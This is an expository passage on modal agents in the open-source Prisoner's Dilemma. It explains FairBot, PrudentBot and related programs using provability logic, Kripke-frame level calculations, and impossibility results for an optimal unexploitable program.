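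Two theorems show that this can't happen when every reference is inside a □. They belong to Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), which consists of ordinary propositional logic, the three rules for □ from the previous section, and Löb's theorem. If GL proves something about unspecified statements p, q and so on, then PA proves the same thing about any arithmetical statements put in their place.

- *Fixed-point theorem.* If p stands only inside □ in the formula φ(p), there is a formula ψ that doesn't contain p, such that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ).
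- *Uniqueness theorem.* If p stands only inside □ in φ(p), and PA proves both ψ ↔ φ(ψ) and ψ′ ↔ φ(ψ′), then PA proves ψ ↔ ψ′.

The equation has a solution by the first theorem, and all its solutions are equivalent by the second, so the two formulas determine both moves. For agents of higher rank, one first solves the matches against the simpler agents and substitutes the results into the equation. The ranks get lower at each step, so the process ends.

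The uniqueness theorem also settles how FairBot plays against its own copy. The equation is p ↔ □p, and its only solution is ⊤, mutual cooperation. Mutual defection seemed to fit too, but a solution has to satisfy the equation *provably*. For ⊥ to be a solution, PA would have to prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥, and so prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

Even the equation p ↔ ¬□p has a solution, although it looks like the paradoxical p ↔ ¬p, which no statement satisfies. The solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. This statement is true and PA doesn't prove it, as the equation requires.

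### Calculating the moves level by level

To evaluate statements that contain □, logicians use Kripke frames, which are collections of possible worlds together with a relation that determines which worlds are visible from which. □X is true in a world if X is true in every world visible from it. For matches between modal agents, a single chain of worlds is enough. Number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each level "see" all the lower ones. The rules are then:

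1. □X holds at a level if X holds at all lower levels.
2. "And", "or", "not" and "if … then" have their usual meanings within each level.
3. Start at level 0 and work upwards. The value that persists at high levels is the actual move.

There are no levels below 0, so at level 0 every statement of the form □X holds, even □⊥.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" holds automatically at level 0, so FairBot cooperates there. DefectBot defects at every level. At level 1 and above, FairBot's condition requires DefectBot to have cooperated at level 0. Since it didn't, FairBot defects at all of these levels, and the actual moves are D and D.

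In the table below, A means that FairBot cooperates and B means that its opponent cooperates. FairBot's rule is always A ↔ □B, and each cell lists FairBot's move first.

| FairBot's opponent | B is equivalent to | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | □A | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| CIMCIC | □(B → A) | C, C | C, C | C, C |

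In the CIMCIC row, both conditions hold automatically at level 0, so both programs cooperate. At level 1, FairBot needs CIMCIC to have cooperated at level 0, and CIMCIC needs "if I cooperate, FairBot does" to have held at level 0. Both conditions are met, so both programs cooperate again, and the same happens at every later level.

The □ ensures that the rules determine every value uniquely. Whether □X holds at level 5 depends only on levels 0 to 4, which are already complete. If a rule referred to the opponent's move without a □, its value at level 5 would depend on another value at level 5, which might depend on the first.

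The post *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains this intuitively by reading "provably" as "at any time before". The levels then resemble the rounds of a repeated game. FairBot cooperates from the first round until its opponent defects, then defects forever. This makes it less forgiving than Tit-for-Tat, which only copies the opponent's last move. Unlike players in a repeated game, however, the programs play only once, so FairBot loses nothing by cooperating with DefectBot at level 0.

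### When to stop, and what the levels mean

A statement □X can change only once, from true to false, because once X fails at some level, □X is false at every later level. If the two formulas contain k different statements that begin with □, nothing changes after level k. One can stop earlier if all of these statements keep their values from one level to the next.

Stopping the calculation when the moves are the same at two successive levels can give the wrong answer, because the moves may still change at a later level. For example, suppose a program called DoubleBot cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so its formula is □□B. Against DefectBot, it cooperates at level 0 and again at level 1, because □B held at level 0. But □B fails at level 1, so DoubleBot defects from level 2 on.

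The method also handles matches whose outcomes are hard to guess. Let CUPOD be the version of CUPOD(k) with no limit on proof length, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. When FairBot meets CUPOD, A ↔ □B and B ↔ ¬□¬A. At level 0, FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. From level 1 on, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. With limits on proof length, this match was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved the same outcome for one particular proof system.

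The moves at high levels are the actual moves, even though no single level describes reality exactly. If PA is sound, then □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and the rest are all false in reality, but at each level some of them are true. At level 0, □⊥ is true, so PA proves everything, including contradictions. At level 1, PA is consistent, but □□⊥ is true, so PA proves that it is inconsistent. Each higher level makes one more of these statements false. Any move by one modal agent against another is equivalent to some finite combination of them, so at high enough levels every statement in the combination is false, as it is in reality. FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot, for example, is equivalent to □⊥.

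The lower levels also show how strong a system must be to prove the outcome. PA proves a statement about the moves of modal agents if it holds at every level. PA+1, which adds the assumption that PA is consistent, proves it if it holds from level 1 on. Each later system adds the consistency of the one before and proves statements that hold from one level higher. The table shows that PA can prove two FairBots cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot takes PA+1, because FairBot cooperates at level 0. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* reports its writer's surprise that even this obvious defection required an assumption of consistency.

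Every match between modal agents settles at some finite level n, so PA+n proves what both programs do. This isn't true of programs in general. Barasz and colleagues note that it is easy to write two formulas whose moves against each other no system in the series can determine.

Löb's theorem becomes a simple induction on levels. Suppose □p → p holds at every level. At level 0, □p holds automatically, so p holds. At level 1, □p holds because p held at level 0, so p holds there too, and the same argument works at every higher level. The Kripke-frames post, which doesn't start from a lowest level, looks for contradictions among the worlds one player imagines, then the worlds the imagined opponent imagines, and so on. The attempt with FairBot's test used the self-referring sentence from Löb's proof and went four worlds deep, compared with two for Payor's test. The post takes this as a sign that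 Payor's test is closer to how people reason about each other. But neither test needs the self-referring sentence when one calculates upwards from level 0, so the difference seems to come from the style of proof rather than from what the programs do.

### What modal agents can respond to

Barasz and colleagues call two programs *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent, PA proves that the two make the same move against it. They call a program *behavioural* if PA proves that it makes the same move against any two such programs. They prove that every modal agent is behavioural.

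A modal agent X decides its move against Y by applying φ to statements about Y's moves against X and against the simpler agents on X's list. It decides its move against Z by applying φ to the corresponding statements about Z. PA proves that each statement about Y is equivalent to the corresponding one about Z, so it also proves that X makes the same move against both.

CliqueBot fails this test, so it isn't a modal agent. Let V be a program that contains a copy of CliqueBot's text and cooperates if and only if the opponent's text matches that copy. Both V and CliqueBot cooperate with CliqueBot and defect against every other opponent, so they are behaviourally equivalent. But CliqueBot cooperates with its own copy and defects against V, because V's text is different.

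This argument wouldn't work for versions A and B of CliqueBot, which differed only in a comment, because each cooperates only with its own text and so they behave differently. Two FairBots with different comments aren't behaviourally equivalent in the strict sense either, since a program that compares texts could cooperate with one and defect against the other. But a modal agent must treat them the same, because the moves of two modal agents against each other depend only on their formulas, and both FairBots have the same formula. Programmers can therefore rewrite FairBot's code without changing the outcome of any match against a modal agent, provided that PA can still derive the formula from the new version.

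The outcome depends on what can be proved about each program's behaviour, not only on the moves it actually makes. FairBot and DoubleBot both defect against DefectBot, but a modal agent that cooperates if and only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot will treat them differently. It cooperates with FairBot, which defects against DefectBot from level 1 on. It defects against DoubleBot, which defects against DefectBot only from level 2 on, so PA+1 can't prove that it does. Replacing FairBot's test with DoubleBot's would therefore lose this agent's cooperation, even though the change seems reasonable because a sound system wouldn't prove that a proof exists unless one did.

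By definition, a modal agent can't respond to its opponent's length, speed or author, or to a password hidden in the opponent's code. It can't use chance or limit its search to proofs of a given length. Barasz and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates if some formal system proves that its opponent is unexploitable and that its opponent cooperates. This program isn't a modal agent, because being unexploitable is a claim about every possible program, and a modal agent's formula can mention only a fixed list of programs.

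Modal agents can play against programs outside the class, but the method then needs separate information about that program's move. For example, PA can prove that FairBot's text differs from CliqueBot's and therefore that CliqueBot defects against FairBot, so the DefectBot row of the table applies.

A modal agent can still be exploitable. CooperateBot is one example, and another is the FairBot from the previous section that uses PA+¬Con(PA), whose test becomes □(□⊥ → B).

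### Checking the results by machine

A computer can fill in the levels. The Barasz paper notes that Kripke frames allow an algorithm to derive the outcome of any match between modal agents, and two of its co-authors wrote a program that checked the paper's results. The formulas are short, so there are few levels to fill in. If someone ran versions of the agents with a limit on proof length, those agents might have to search for an impractically long time to reach the same moves. However, filling in levels requires already having the formulas, and showing that a particular piece of code follows its formula still requires a proof about that code.

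A calculator of this kind also relies on the theorems that justify the level method, and its own code could contain mistakes. A proof assistant offers a stricter check, because a small trusted program (the kernel) verifies every step of a proof. In 2026, A. M. Berns released Formalized Agent Foundations, a library for the proof assistant Lean. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with no limit on proof length, as in this section, so it has no measure of proof length. It also has no evaluator, which would run one program against another. Duclaux and colleagues built both for their own Lean formalisation, which covers programs with limited proof searches.

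## Should a program defect against opponents that cooperate with everyone?

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot but could earn 3 by defecting. It cooperates because it checks only whether its opponent cooperates with it, which both CooperateBot and another FairBot do. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw and designed PrudentBot to fix it.

### PrudentBot

```
# PrudentBot, given the source code of Y
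if PA proves "Y(PrudentBot) = C" and PA+1 proves "Y(DefectBot) = D":
    return C
else: return D
```

The condition before "and" is FairBot's test. The condition after it, the DefectBot test, is meant to separate opponents that cooperate only conditionally from those that always cooperate.

*Claim.* PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

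*Proof.*

- *Unexploitable.* PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and PA is sound.
- *CooperateBot.* CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PA+1 is sound, so it can't prove otherwise, and PrudentBot defects.
- *FairBot.* PA+1 proves that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it also proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot therefore passes the DefectBot test, and PA can verify that it does. Let A be the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, and B the statement that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. Only FairBot's test remains, so PA ⊢ □B → A, and FairBot's code gives PA ⊢ □A → B. The proof for two separately written FairBots began with the same two lines, and the rest of it gives PA ⊢ A ∧ B.
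- *Its own copy.* PrudentBot, too, would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. So the copy passes the DefectBot test for the same reason, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. ∎

Suppose four PrudentBots, four FairBots and two CooperateBots play a tournament like Howard's. Each FairBot earns 2 from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 18. Each PrudentBot earns 2 from each of seven opponents and 3 from each of the two CooperateBots, for a total of 20. Each CooperateBot earns nothing from the PrudentBots and 2 from each of its other five opponents, for a total of 10.

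### Why the DefectBot test uses PA+1

Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot would cooperate with every opponent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that any of them ever defects. A DefectBot test in PA would therefore reject all three.

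The level method gives the same result. A test in PA checks all lower levels, while a test in PA+1 checks all of them except level 0. In the table, the "PA-only version" is PrudentBot with PA used for both tests. Each cell lists the move of PrudentBot or its PA-only version first.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
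| PrudentBot and its copy | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |
| PA-only version and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PA-only version and its copy | C, C | D, D | D, D |

At level 0, every proof condition holds automatically, so the PA-only version cooperates with DefectBot. When it plays its copy, each program's DefectBot test at level 1 requires the other to have defected against DefectBot at level 0. Both fail this test and defect. PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, but its test uses PA+1, which excludes that level. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, so its copy passes the test at every level.

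The PA-only version defects against every modal agent, not just its copy. Every □ condition holds at level 0, so a modal agent makes the same move there against everyone. To pass both tests in PA, the agent would have to cooperate with the PA-only version and defect against DefectBot at that level, which is impossible. A comment on the LessWrong post in which Barasz and colleagues announced their results makes the general point that if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with one program, PA can't prove that it defects against another.

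### Why PrudentBot needs a third program

Barasz and colleagues prove that no rank 0 agent, meaning one whose formula mentions only the opponent's move against that agent, can do what PrudentBot does. So although the DefectBot test may seem a clumsy way to find out about the current opponent, PrudentBot can't be replaced by an agent that ignores matches that aren't taking place.

*Theorem.* Let X be a modal agent of rank 0. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

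*Proof.* Let φ be X's formula, so that X's move against any Y is φ applied to Y's move against X.

1. PA ⊢ X(FairBot) = C, by assumption.
2. PA ⊢ □[X(FairBot) = C], from line 1 by necessitation.
3. PA ⊢ FairBot(X) = C, from line 2 and FairBot's code.
4. PA ⊢ CooperateBot(X) = C, from CooperateBot's code.
5. PA ⊢ X(FairBot) = C ↔ X(CooperateBot) = C, because lines 3 and 4 make the two inputs to φ provably equivalent.
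6. PA ⊢ X(CooperateBot) = C, from lines 1 and 5. ∎

FairBot cooperates with X only if the assumption in line 1 is true. So every rank 0 agent X that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, because both opponents provably cooperate with X and X's formula depends on nothing else about them. FairBot and CooperateBot treat DefectBot differently, and PrudentBot's formula includes how its opponent treats DefectBot.

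Readers of the announcement proposed rank 0 alternatives anyway. One of these programs defects if PA proves a contradiction, and otherwise cooperates if PA proves that both players will make the same move. It is unexploitable, cooperates with its copy and defects against CooperateBot. But against FairBot, it defects at level 0 while FairBot cooperates. Neither program then finds the proof it needs at level 1, so both defect there and at every later level.

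The proposer thought the problem might lie with FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would behave exactly like CooperateBot, and defecting against it would be right. The proposed program defects only in that hypothetical case, but FairBot can't prove that the case doesn't hold, so it actually defects. Someone replied that a good decision theory should still achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot, but offered this as a strong intuition, not an argument. I don't think the theorem can settle this disagreement, since it shows only that the two aims conflict at rank 0.

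A later design, called TemptedBot here, also avoids third programs. It uses a weak proof system W and a stronger one S.

```
# TemptedBot, given the source code of Y
if W proves "Y(TemptedBot) = C": return D
else if S proves "Y(TemptedBot) = C": return C
else: return D
```

A proof in the weak system is meant to identify an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. The designer of this test worried that PrudentBot's test was unrealistic, because a real opponent given DefectBot's code instead of PrudentBot's might notice something odd and investigate rather than play. One reply was that this problem doesn't arise in the formal model, where the opponent's move against DefectBot is only the result of another calculation.

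Let W be PA and S be PA+1. TemptedBot exploits CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. Two copies of TemptedBot defect at level 0, where W's condition holds automatically. That defection makes W's condition fail at level 1, while S's condition does not depend on level 0, so both copies cooperate from level 1 on. TemptedBot is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only if S proves that its opponent cooperates.

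But it has rank 0, so it can't cooperate with FairBot. Another reply explained that FairBot would have to prove that W has no proof of FairBot's cooperation, which requires a system that proves W consistent. Even a stronger system doesn't help if proofs can have any length. Suppose a FairBot with some sound system did cooperate with TemptedBot. It would have found a proof that TemptedBot cooperates, and W could check that proof along with FairBot's code. W would then prove that FairBot cooperates, so TemptedBot would defect, which contradicts FairBot's proof. The same argument applies to PrudentBot. The designer also suggested using the same system for W and S, with a short limit on proof length for W and a long one for S. That version might avoid the problem, since the proof of FairBot's cooperation could be too long for W's limit.

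### What the DefectBot test costs

PrudentBot defects against some programs that would cooperate with it. One is DoubleBot from the previous section, which has □□B in place of FairBot's □B. DoubleBot is unexploitable because if it cooperates, PA proves □B, so by soundness □B is true, and by soundness again B is true. DoubleBot also cooperates with its copy and with FairBot, because all these programs cooperate at level 0 and therefore at every later level.

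DoubleBot fails the DefectBot test, though, because it defects against DefectBot only from level 2 on. The table shows the consequences.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleBot and DefectBot | C, D | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and DoubleBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot with PA+2 and DoubleBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |

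At level 2, PrudentBot's DefectBot test checks level 1, where DoubleBot still cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects. DoubleBot's two boxes delay its response until level 4, when it defects too, so each program gets 1 instead of 2. If the DefectBot test uses PA+2, it ignores levels 0 and 1, so DoubleBot passes and both programs cooperate at every level.

A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 fails the original test for the same reason, since it also cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1. A PrudentBot that uses PA+1 for FairBot's test and PA+2 for the DefectBot test fails for this reason too. In the discussion of the announcement, one of the paper's co-authors said that for two PrudentBots to cooperate, each one's DefectBot test must use a system strong enough to prove the consistency of the system that the other uses for FairBot's test. Two FairBots don't have this problem.

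Barasz and colleagues point out that PrudentBot can safely cooperate with more programs if it runs the DefectBot test in a much stronger system, PA+n for some large n. It remains unexploitable because FairBot's test stays in PA. CooperateBot still fails the DefectBot test, because no sound system proves that it defects. But for any n, PrudentBot also defects against a program with n + 1 boxes in place of DoubleBot's two, because that program cooperates with DefectBot up to level n. One reader suggested using set theory, which is stronger than every PA+n, though the resulting program would no longer be a modal agent.

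A strict PrudentBot can defect against programs that randomize, even if they would return its cooperation. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the move. It therefore cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so a strict PrudentBot defects against it. Oesterheld loosens the test to require only a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.9, for example, they cooperate and each earns 2. With θ = 0.99, PrudentBot defects and averages 1.1, while the ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.95.

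PrudentBot also cooperates with some programs it could exploit. A program that defects against DefectBot and cooperates with everything else passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and earns 2, when it could earn 3 by defecting.

### The case for exploiting CooperateBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues argue that seeing this as a virtue treats CooperateBot too much like a person. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus has a "choice" too. It could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot. To cooperate in return, the host would have to go out and infect people, which nobody feels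 obliged to do.

They admit that the example is facetious, but its point is general. Almost anything that doesn't respond to predictions of a player's behaviour can count as a CooperateBot in a suitably constructed game. In their announcement, Barasz and colleagues add that a program shouldn't make concessions to a rock just because the rock happened not to fall on it.

The paper acknowledges two limits to this argument. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate in response, negotiating with it might make sense, but then it wouldn't be a CooperateBot. If the host cared about the virus as much as about friends, the payoffs would have to include that concern, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument answers the moral objection only if the payoffs include everything the player cares about. Someone who assigns a payoff of 3 to exploiting a trusting opponent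 has already decided that the opponent's loss doesn't matter.

Another argument applies when successful programs multiply. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 2 from each opponent, as much as a FairBot does, so CooperateBots can become common by chance. A DefectBot that then appears earns 3 from each CooperateBot. PrudentBots at first keep CooperateBots from spreading, because a CooperateBot earns 0 against them, but the reader who raised the problem doubted that this would last. Once there are no CooperateBots, FairBots do as well as PrudentBots and can gradually replace them, after which CooperateBots can spread again. Whether this happens depends on how new programs arise and spread, which can be studied with population models.

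### The case against

The DefectBot test makes PrudentBot more complicated, and one reader of the announcement warned that other programs are less likely to cooperate with a complicated program. A longer program is no obstacle to an unlimited proof search, but a limited search may stop before it finds the proof it needs. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a PrudentBot with a limited proof search exists.

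They also suggested subtracting a penalty from PrudentBot's payoff for its additional search. Suppose the penalty is c per game, and PrudentBot's payoffs otherwise differ from FairBot's only against CooperateBots, where PrudentBot gets one unit more. The search then raises PrudentBot's average payoff only if the share of CooperateBots among its opponents is greater than c. If c is 0.05, more than one opponent in twenty must be a CooperateBot.

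Exploiting CooperateBot can also lead other programs to defect. The announcement of a 2013 contest on LessWrong, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that simulates its opponent playing against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates in that simulation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, FairBot earns 2 against this entry, while PrudentBot and the entry defect against each other and get 1 each. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot therefore gains T − R from each CooperateBot and loses R − P against each program like the sample entry. With these payoffs, exploiting CooperateBots raises PrudentBot's total score if they outnumber such programs. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in Oesterheld's note, CooperateBots would have to be more than twice as common.

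The sample entry is easy to fool, because it tests its opponent against only one text. A program could cooperate with that text and exploit every other CooperateBot. It could even defect against the sample entry and earn 3.

A reader of the Barasz announcement extended the idea to a ladder of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher program runs its opponent against the program one level below and copies the opponent's move, so level 1 does the same as the sample entry. FairBot cooperates with the whole ladder and earns 2 at every level. PrudentBot earns 3 at level 0 and 1 at every higher level. Over the first three levels, FairBot earns a total of 6 and PrudentBot earns 5.

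If an unexploitable deterministic program defects against CooperateBot at level 0, where it gets 3, it must defect against the entire ladder. Otherwise, there would be a lowest level at which it cooperates. The opponent at that level copies the move the program made against the opponent one level below, which was to defect, so the program would get 0.

The reader thought that a cleverer program might accept one such loss in return for cooperation at all the higher levels. The reply in PrudentBot's defense was that CooperateBots occur naturally, while the higher programs on the ladder probably don't. The exception was a player who expects to meet those programs more often than CooperateBots. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, FairBot starts to earn more than PrudentBot at exactly that point.

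## Is there a best unexploitable program?

FairBot outscores PrudentBot against some opponents and scores lower against others. Every program does worse than others against some opponent, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. An opponent can also favour X. A reader discussing the announcement by Barasz and colleagues described ServantOfX, which cooperates with X and defects against everything else. Even CooperateBot would win a ten-player tournament against nine of its own servants, scoring 18 points to each servant's 10.

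These opponents compare texts, which modal agents can't do, so their existence doesn't rule out a best program among modal agents. But Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to one.

### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

Suppose a modal agent X cooperates with some modal agent W, and another modal agent Y defects against W. For a large enough n, PA+n proves both moves. Let Z be the program that cooperates if and only if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Z is also a modal agent, and it cooperates with X and defects against Y. If Z's test instead required a proof that its opponent *defects* against W, Z would cooperate with Y and defect against X. So whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, each earns more than the other against some modal opponent.

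Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with TrollBot, for which W is DefectBot.

```
# TrollBot, given the source code of Y
if PA proves "Y(DefectBot) = C": return C
else: return D
```

CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot earn 1. No unexploitable program can earn more than 1, because TrollBot would have to cooperate, and it does so only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. PA is sound, so any such opponent does cooperate with DefectBot, which exploits it.

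The encyclopedia article *Modal combat* uses TrollBot to show that no program meets one natural standard for an ideal program, which is to be unexploitable and to achieve cooperation with every opponent that some program can induce to cooperate. CooperateBot gets TrollBot to cooperate, but no unexploitable program does, modal or not. A program that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against it scores even higher than CooperateBot against TrollBot, getting 3, but it gets 0 against DefectBot.

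One could reply that FairBot makes no mistake in its game with TrollBot, and does badly there only because it sensibly defects against DefectBot. A standard of optimality might then require a program to make the right move in each game, regardless of how other opponents respond to that move. Barasz and colleagues considered this reply in their announcement, and their other two obstacles are cases where it fails.

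### An opponent that modal agents can't recognise

```
# JustBot, given the source code of Y
if PA proves "Y(FairBot) = C": return C
else: return D
```

In this code, "FairBot" stands for the text of one particular FairBot, which JustBot contains. JustBot and that FairBot search for a proof of the same statement, so they make the same move against every opponent. But the statement is about FairBot's game with the opponent, and JustBot uses it to decide its move in its own game with that opponent.

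A program that compares texts can take advantage of this.

```
# Exploiter, given the source code of Y
if Y == fairbot_source: return C
else: return D
```

PA can prove that this program cooperates with FairBot, because a proof can trace the program's computation. JustBot finds the proof and cooperates. The exploiter defects because JustBot's text differs from FairBot's, so the exploiter earns 3 and JustBot gets 0. Against FairBot itself, the exploiter cooperates and each earns 2.

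No modal agent can do the same. JustBot and FairBot are behaviourally equivalent, so every modal agent makes the same move against both. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so the agent also cooperates with JustBot.

JustBot is thus unexploitable if only modal agents can enter, but exploitable if any program can. Two JustBots cooperate, because PA proves that JustBot cooperates with FairBot. When only modal agents are allowed, this pair is a program equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching. The pair is no longer an equilibrium when all programs are allowed, because either player can switch to the exploiter and earn 3 instead of 2.

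If each game is judged separately, the right moves are to defect against JustBot and cooperate with FairBot, but no modal agent can do both. Barasz and colleagues suggest that a slightly larger class of programs, whose formulas can refer to all programs, might remove some of the obstacles. A program in that class could refuse to cooperate unless it had a proof that its opponent was unexploitable, and no sound system can prove that JustBot is. If such a program were itself unexploitable, it would still get only 1 against TrollBot.

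### An opponent that cooperates too late

WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each number K. WaitFairBot_K cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with it. In symbols, with B for the opponent's cooperation and □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, its formula is

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → B).

The first condition matters even though PA+K is consistent. PA+K can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates with anyone.

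In the level method, the consistency condition fails at levels 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against every opponent at those levels. From level K+1 on, it cooperates as long as the opponent has cooperated at level K and every level since. To get this cooperation, the opponent must therefore cooperate at level K even though WaitFairBot_K has defected at every lower level.

Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate mutually with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They left out the full proof because it had grown too long, but there is a short proof using the levels. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from level n on, and let K be at least n. X's move at level K depends only on its opponent's moves at lower levels, against X and against simpler agents. WaitFairBot_K and DefectBot both defect in all these cases,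 so X defects against WaitFairBot_K at level K, as it does against DefectBot. WaitFairBot_K's condition therefore fails from level K+1 on.

The table shows several opponents of WaitFairBot₂, with the opponent's move first.

| Opponent of WaitFairBot₂ | Level 0 | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, D | C, D | C, C |
| FairBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
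| FairBot using PA+3 | C, D | C, D | C, C |
| WaitFairBot₂ | D, D | D, D | D, D |

A FairBot that uses PA+3 ignores its opponent's moves at levels 0 to 2, so it is still cooperating when WaitFairBot₂ starts cooperating. In general, a FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. Each of these FairBots therefore cooperates with some unexploitable agent, but no unexploitable modal agent cooperates with all of them.

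Readers of the announcement discussed whether a program should give such opponents the benefit of the doubt. One suggested cooperating with very long programs when a proof search fails. The objection was that people could then write programs that are hard to analyse and have them defect. Another reader worried that defecting whenever the search fails would mean defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter. The reply was that this depends on how the smarter program uses its abilities. A program can keep complicated strategies for difficult cases and still act at once on a simple proof that its opponent cooperates. FairBot and PrudentBot can cooperate with such a program even if they can't predict all its other moves.

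### Is FairBot the only program of its kind?

Even without a best program overall, FairBot might be the only reasonable choice among simple ones. Payor's test and an early definition by Slepnev are both equivalent to FairBot's. In 2026, the post *Is there only one FairBot?* asked whether every rank 0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with a copy of itself is equivalent to FairBot.

A reader who had worked on the problem with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, replied that this is true at modal depth 1 and false at depth 2 and above. Modal depth is the largest number of boxes nested inside one another in a formula. The reader listed the possible programs at depth 1 without fully deriving the list, but it is easy to check.

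A rank 0 formula of depth 1 can depend only on whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, whether PA proves that the opponent defects, and whether PA proves a contradiction, so there are four cases.

| What PA proves about the opponent | What an unexploitable program must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | Either move | The opponent really cooperates. |
| It defects | Defect | DefectBot is such an opponent. |
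| Neither | Defect | The opponent may cooperate only if PA is inconsistent. |
| Both | Either move | This never happens if PA is consistent. |

Two cases leave a free choice, so there are four programs. The first always defects. The second cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, so it never does. The third, WaitFairBot₀, cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates, but it defects against its own copy. The fourth, FairBot, cooperates in both free cases and is the only one that cooperates with its own copy, so the answer for depth 1 is correct.

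At depth 2, the reply's counterexample is DoubleBot, whose test is □□B. The reply also gives FairBot with PA+1 and the programs with three or more boxes, so there are infinitely many counterexamples. Another is the program from the previous section that cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that both players make the same move. Its formula has no nested boxes, but it mentions the program's own move. Rewritten to mention only the opponent's move, the formula becomes ¬□⊥ ∧ □(B ↔ ¬□⊥), which has depth 2, so the program does not contradict the result for depth 1.

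The original FairBot is not the best of these programs either. It scores 2 against PrudentBot, where a FairBot that uses PA+1 scores 1, but it scores only 1 against WaitFairBot₀, where the PA+1 version scores 2.

A further comment on the post connects PrudentBot's defection against DoubleBot with provable safety. PA+1 can't prove that DoubleBot defects against DefectBot, so it can't prove that DoubleBot is unexploitable. But PA+1 can't prove that FairBot is unexploitable either. For example, if an opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent, then at level 1 FairBot cooperates and the opponent defects. PrudentBot's test is narrower than a test for provable safety, since it covers only the opponent's game against DefectBot.

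### Older impossibility results

Economists had already proved limits on what a program can do when it reads its opponent's code. Anderlini (1990) showed in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. The result holds even if all the machines are economic optimisers. Anderlini's explanation was that it is impossible to always decide whether a player is rational.

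A matching game shows how such a limit can arise. Suppose program M wins if both players choose the same side of a coin, and its opponent wins if they choose different sides. The opponent can run M on the opponent's own source code, see which side M chooses, and choose the other. If M always outputs a move, it loses to this opponent, even though the other move would have won.

This difficulty doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to either move. An opponent that cooperates with everything except X only has to compare the other program's text with X's, which is computable. Barasz and colleagues describe their obstacles as an echo of the older results, but the causes are partly different.

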